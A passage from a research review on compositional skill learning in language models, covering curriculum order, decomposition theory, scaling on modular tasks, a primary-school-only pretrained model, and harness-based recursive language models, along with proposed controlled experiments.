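| Llama3.2-3B | Totals of 16 to 19 parts | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Totals of 16 to 19 parts | 51% | 59% | 58% |

RL made a large difference in several cases. The order of the training problems had almost no effect in any of them, with hard-to-easy and mixed schedules giving similar results. Order also didn't change the length of the models' answers, which may be why it didn't change their accuracy. SFT sometimes made models worse at the harder problems.

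These results seem to conflict with those of *Select and Improve* and Shin and colleagues, where RL on long chains alone could fail completely. The difference is probably that a shuffled set always includes some short problems. Mordig and colleagues trained on chains of at most five steps, which the smallest Llama model already solved 39% of the time. If this explanation is right, a model needs some problems it can sometimes solve, but it doesn't need to see them first.

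The tests by Mordig and colleagues measure length generalisation, since the harder problems repeat a familiar structure. They don't show whether factorials should come before combinations. They also don't show whether training order speeds up learning, because the researchers compared only final scores.

The studies that favour an easy-to-hard order report small gains. Sorting DECOMP's 4,500 problems from easy to hard raised the MATH score from 50.8% to 51.6%, or four problems out of 500, and the AIME 2025 score from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one problem out of 30. Li and colleagues raised scores by 0.6 to 1.6 points by training on decomposed, original and hybrid problems in three successive stages.

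Their ablations let us compare the effects of order and content. When trained on two of the three kinds of problem, Qwen2.5-7B got these average scores on the seven tests. All the data came from MATH.

| Problems in training | Shuffled | In two stages, easier kind first |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed and original | 43.4% | 43.2% |
| Original and hybrid | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Decomposed and hybrid | 45.7% | 46.9% |

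Replacing the original problems with hybrid ones added 2.3 points to the shuffled score. Staging added up to 1.8 points, but only when the second stage used the hybrid problems. The comparison includes no run in the opposite order, so the benefit could come from finishing on the kind of problem that most resembles the harder tests. It could also come from starting a new training run at each stage.

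*Composition-RL* reports a larger effect. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three. Its average score was 34.4% after the pairs and 36.4% after the chains, compared with 31.4% when it trained on pairs from the start. Each stage continued from the previous one, so extra training may account for some of the rise. Another version joined a problem to a second one only once the model could solve the first every time, which should be close to an ideal schedule. The model trained this way scored 30.4%, compared with 30.3% for the model trained on the ordinary 12,000 pairs.

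The strongest argument for curricula is theoretical. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, study a learner that has to predict the result of a long calculation in which every step applies the same unknown rule. At step t, the rule π turns the previous state and the next input into a new state:

s_t = π(s_{t−1}, w_t)

One example is keeping a running total on a clock face, where the current hour is the state and the number to add is the input. The learner must give the state after T steps. Since each state contains everything the next step needs from earlier ones, any stretch of the calculation is a shorter problem of the same kind. A learner can master short stretches, join them into longer ones, and repeat.

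The researchers prove two advantages for a learner that uses the recursive method. In the first setting, inspired by SFT, the learner can request the correct state at any step it chooses. Labelling every step of a T-step solution takes at least on the order of T labels. The recursive method needs about 2^√(log T), up to constants and smaller factors in the exponent, which grows more slowly than any power of T. Ignoring those factors, a million steps would need about 22 labels. The real number would be larger, but the gap between the two methods widens as T grows.

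The second setting is inspired by RL, where the learner starts from a weak model and can check only final answers. Training directly on long problems requires the weak model to solve them sometimes, whereas the recursive method requires it to solve only short blocks of length B. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves a 10-step block 35% of the time but a 100-step problem only about once in 38,000 attempts.

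The theorem is compatible with the result of Mordig and colleagues, who reordered a fixed set of problems that the models could already partly solve. In the theory, the learner creates the short problems itself and uses its solutions to build the longer ones, so the benefit comes from decomposition, which also determines the order. The theory also covers only one rule applied repeatedly, with no randomness and no need to look back beyond the current state, so it doesn't cover a problem that combines combinatorics with number theory.

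Together, the experiments suggest that the choice of problems usually matters more than their order. Decomposition helps most when a model rarely or never solves the full problem, because it supplies problems the model can learn from.

### Holding out a pair of subjects

All the mathematics tests in these studies are general ones, and a higher score on AIME doesn't reveal whether the newly solved problems required new combinations. A direct test would hold out a pair of subjects and match everything else. MATH sorts its problems into seven subjects, which make 21 pairs. Researchers could hold out the pair of counting and number theory and train three copies of a model:

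- The first copy trains on single-subject problems from all seven subjects.
- The second trains on problems that fuse two subjects, from the 20 other pairs.
- The third trains on fused problems from all 21 pairs.

The second copy would still train on problems that fuse counting with algebra and number theory with geometry, so it would practise both subjects in combinations but never with each other. All three copies need the same number of training tokens and updates, and the same model should write all the solutions. The single-subject problems should also be about as hard for the original model as the fused ones. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the weakness of the comparisons above.

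If the second copy beat the first on new problems that combine counting with number theory, practice at combining subjects would have carried over to a new pair of subjects. If only the third copy did well, the model would need practice on each pair, as the inequality provers of Zhao, Geng and colleagues seemed to. The test should include chained problems, like the one about the GCD of 495 and 60, and integrated ones, like the one about 625 people. To find out whether order matters, researchers would train each copy again on the same problems, once sorted from easy to hard and once from hard to easy.

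The test would need many problems, because most of the gains at equal data volume are between 1 and 4 points, and a score near 50% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Repeating the experiment with each of the 21 pairs held out in turn would give enough problems to detect gains of that size, and the result would not depend on one unusually favorable pair.

Subject labels would leave a little overlap between topics, because some ordinary counting problems already involve divisibility. Researchers would therefore also need to measure pass@k on the held-out pair before training.

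## Do the limits persist in larger models and in models with tools?

Most training experiments so far have used models with at most about 30 billion parameters that could not use a calculator or run a program. The models may have failed because they were too small or because they had to do everything in text. Researchers also suggested in 2023 that the networks' design might limit them at any size.

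### Multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested transformers, the network design used by nearly all language models, on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing the best numbers from a list. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, in sizes up to three digits by three and two digits by four, to test whether the models just had too little training. It was almost perfect on new problems of these sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on solutions that showed every step, and when they continued training long after accuracy had levelled off.

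Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model hadn't learned the procedure and was matching parts of new problems to similar parts of its training data. The models also picked up shortcuts for digits of a product that need little work. For example, 7 × 49 must end in 3 because 7 × 9 does. Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors accumulate exponentially in long solutions, and that step-by-step solutions can't remove the basic limitation of writing one token at a time. They suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on complex combined tasks.

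The multiplication evidence mostly concerns length generalisation. A model that can multiply two three-digit numbers can already do every kind of step needed to multiply two four-digit numbers, and only has to do more of them. Later work also weakens the case against the architecture. In *Beyond Single-Task*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on adding numbers of one to five digits, and it then got 95% of 30-digit additions right. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, got 72%, and QwQ-32B got 32%. If errors in different digits are independent, these scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of 99.8%, 98.9% and 96.3%.

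The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because it had just practised addition, and long addition is simpler than long multiplication. But all three models are transformers, and one of the smaller ones did best, so neither architecture nor size alone explains how far a model can extend a procedure.

### Scaling up artificial tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested the effect of size on new combinations instead of longer problems. They built their tasks from modules, which are grids of numbers. Each task selects a few modules, multiplies each one by a weight, adds them up and uses the total to turn an input into an output. With three modules, the formula is:

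y = Ω × ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + z₃Θ₃) × x)

Here x is the input, y is the output, each Θ is a module, and each z is a module's weight, from 0.5 to 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a fixed grid that produces the final output.

The ReLU step makes these tasks resemble integrated problems. Suppose one module gives −3 for some input and another gives 5, both with a weight of 1. Their sum is 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU to each output before adding gives 0 + 5 = 5 instead. Solving the parts separately and adding the answers therefore gives the wrong result, so a network has to learn how the modules merge.

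Choosing exactly three of 16 modules, each with one of six weights, gives 120,960 tasks. Redhardt and colleagues trained networks on some of the possible tasks and tested them on the rest, holding out as many as 99% in some experiments. Adding training tasks and making the networks larger both improved results on unseen combinations, even though larger networks had more capacity to memorise the training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for a near-perfect score grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

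They also proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task would take exponentially more capacity. The proof shows that an efficient network exists, but not that training will find it.

Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the modules well. Every module had to appear in training, and no group of modules could be combined only with one another. Scores fell when some modules were rare in training, but not when a few were very common.

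These conditions matter for curriculum design because a curriculum can include every building block and still leave them in disconnected groups. For example, it might combine factorials with combinations, and prime factors with GCDs, but never combine blocks across the two pairs. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for their own tasks, different sets of modules can then produce identical training data but disagree about the missing combinations, so more data of this kind can't show which set is right. Training each block in isolation is the extreme case, because every block forms its own group. A language model may still handle the missing combinations if its pretraining has already connected the blocks.

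*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) similarly found that vision models' ability to handle new combinations depended on the diversity of the training data, not just its amount.

The evidence from Redhardt and colleagues comes mostly from plain networks without the transformer's attention mechanism. Transformers needed less data in their experiments. But every task used the same rule for merging modules, whereas solving a mathematics problem often requires working out how the parts fit together. Nobody knows the full list of building blocks behind real text, so developers also can't easily check whether their data meets the coverage conditions.

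### The order in which skills appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked which skills models learn first from real pretraining data. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. They tested the models on 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones. For example, turning "run" into "running" and writing a word in capitals are simple tasks, and turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines them.

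A model counted as having learned a task once its accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than either part. In 19 cases it learned the combined task before one of the parts, and in three before both. Models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation between the 1-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 was 0.72.

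Under the product baseline, which multiplies a model's accuracies on the parts, a model needs about 89% on each of two parts to reach 80% on the combination. Even a model that combines the parts perfectly should therefore usually reach 80% on them first. So the order in which a model learns the parts and the combination doesn't show whether it built the combined skill from the parts or whether combining them took extra learning.

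Liu and colleagues predicted a combined task's accuracy curve during pretraining from the curves of tasks that the model represents similarly. The average error was 13.5 points larger when they used only simple tasks than when they also used other combined tasks. Combined tasks may therefore share something that their parts lack, which would fit the view that combining is a separate skill. But combined tasks also tend to be harder and to appear later, and that alone could make their curves similar.

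### A model limited to primary school

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American pupils up to Grade 5, at about age 11. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters from scratch on this text, and trained control models of the same sizes on unfiltered pages. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the largest model trained on the filtered text described "a cat with two faces".

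The researchers tested all the models on generated mathematics questions for each school grade. Larger models did much better on material up to Grade 5 and somewhat better on Grades 6 and 7, where the problems still overlap with primary-school arithmetic. On Grade 8 problems, all three sizes of LittleLearner scored at the bottom of the scale. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the largest solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as its control.

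Further training didn't close the gap. SFT followed by RL improved LittleLearner on primary-school problems but helped only modestly on later grades, where the control gained much more. The results were no different whether the RL problems came from primary school or from all grades. Putting three worked examples in the prompt didn't help above Grade 5 either.

The Grade 8 result mainly concerns missing building blocks, because the corpus leaves out the algebra those problems require. The earlier experiments likely explain the RL result, since RL failed in them when a model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. LittleLearner's SFT stage contained only primary-school material, so the model was never taught the missing blocks through written solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a large model with a restricted background could combine new blocks after learning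 them.

The gains in Grades 6 and 7 are more direct evidence about combining skills. They suggest that a larger model can make better use of the same primary-school skills, although the improvement was partial and the largest model had only 5 billion parameters.

LittleLearner also didn't learn in the order of a school curriculum. It was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, although single-digit division is easier and pupils need it first. A designer who introduces helper concepts in the order people learn them may therefore misjudge which ones a model lacks.

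### Letting a program do the combining

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, argue that people underuse strong models by giving them whole problems to solve in one go. They point out that these models outperform the best people in the hardest mathematics and programming contests but struggle with long tasks that look easy. They think the next large improvement will come from models that split up tasks and manage the pieces themselves.

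This requires a harness, the program around a model that controls what each call to the model contains and what happens to the answer. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) accept that the strongest transformers are still poor at combining familiar skills in new ways. They argue that a good harness can compensate by turning an unfamiliar task into calls that each resemble the model's training data.

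Their example is the recursive language model (RLM), which works in a programming environment where it can write code to split a long input, call a model on each piece and combine the results. After training on short inputs, it also worked on inputs 8 to 32 times longer, and its strategy carried over to other subjects that split up in the same way. In a separate replication, Ben Burtenshaw trained Qwen3-4B on 32,000-token inputs, and the skill carried over to 256,000-token inputs and to a different task with 128,000-token inputs.

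These results show length generalisation and the transfer of one strategy between subjects, but not that a model can combine skills it learned separately. LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark, is a harder test of the idea. Its problems link many smaller ones that models can solve individually. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab gave GPT-5.2 an easier version of the benchmark with about 500 problems.

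| Problems | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 in an RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% |

Much of the large gain in logic and chess comes from the programming environment, because the model can write a solver for such problems. In mathematics and computer science, the model did worse with this environment. It often tried every possibility until the program crashed, and it rarely checked the answers to the smaller problems.

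Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the failed attempts and write advice for the model. Claude Code explained how the problems fit together, worked through an invented example and warned against brute force. The overall score rose to 65.6%. Similar advice generally made GPT-5.2 worse when it worked without the harness. Zhang and Khattab think this happened because it is hard to keep track of so many parts in written reasoning.

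The rise from 50.6% to 65.6% probably overstates how much the advice helps, since the advice came from failures on the same benchmark. It still suggests that GPT-5.2 could solve many of the parts but lacked a good way to organise them.

When a harness does all the combining, the network doesn't learn to combine anything. This was the case in the loop that Gorceix and colleagues used for Gaussian elimination, where they fixed the order of the steps in advance. In an RLM, the model writes the program, so the network still has to choose how to split the problem, while the harness stores intermediate results and passes them on. GPT-5.2's mistakes in mathematics were mostly in the work left to the network, and the written advice reduced how much of that work it had to do.

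Another risk is that the model combines the pieces in the wrong way. Suppose a model has to count the people who sent a set of emails, and the harness splits the emails into two groups. If Alice and Bob sent the emails in the first group and Alice, Bob and Carol sent those in the second, adding the counts gives five people instead of three. Adding would be correct if the task were to count emails. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) used this pair of tasks to test whether training a model to work in an RLM makes it add when it shouldn't.

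The experiment, published on the blog of the software company Braintrust, was inconclusive. The trained model and the original each made the double-counting mistake in 2 of 13 problems in one run and 1 of 13 in another. The trained model's relative loss of accuracy on the task of counting people was 8 points in the first run and 46 in the second, although only the random seed had changed. Hurley also didn't check whether the model treated the two tasks as alike, and the predicted mistake depends on this.

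Tools also change which problems are integrated. A model that can run code can compute C(1000,500) almost instantly and divide by 2 until the result is odd, which turns the problem into a chain. But C(10¹²,5×10¹¹) has about 300 billion digits, so the model needs the subtraction method again. With code, a solver still has to merge the parts, but only for larger numbers.

### What a decisive test would need

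The strongest systems can combine known ideas in new ways. In 2026, AI systems solved open research problems, so their proofs could not have been copied from existing solutions. But we can't tell from these successes, or from the benchmark scores of strong models, which training made them possible. A proof may also depend on tools or on a long search through failed attempts. To find out whether building blocks alone would have been enough, developers would have to train otherwise identical systems without the combined problems.

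Outside researchers could run a smaller version of that comparison on models whose training data they know. Abdulsalam and colleagues did this with a small transformer and artificial symbols. The LittleLearner experiment extends the approach to ordinary text with a moderate amount of computing. Its largest model took 100 hours to pretrain on eight Nvidia B200 processors, and a model ten times larger would need roughly ten times as much computing for the same number of tokens.

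To test whether models can combine topics, the filter would have to remove pages that combine them instead of removing whole topics. For example, it could keep pages about C(n,k) and pages about prime factors but drop any page that uses both. At each of several model sizes, researchers would train one model on this corpus and another on an equally large corpus that still includes the combined pages. They would first check that both models had mastered the separate topics, then give them problems such as counting the factors of 2 in C(1000,500).

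If the gap between the two models closed as they grew, size would be making up for the missing practice on combinations. Larger models would still need to see the combinations in training if the gap stayed the same. Repeating the tests with a programming environment would show how much of any remaining gap comes from calculation and bookkeeping. Problems too large to compute directly, like the one with 300 billion digits, would show whether the model had found the method.

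The filter would need to be very strict. Li and colleagues searched their primary-school corpus for 126 phrases from later grades and found matches in 0.09% of the passages, or about 79 million tokens if those passages were of average length. Many of the matches may be harmless, but a few clear explanations of the subtraction trick could invalidate the test.
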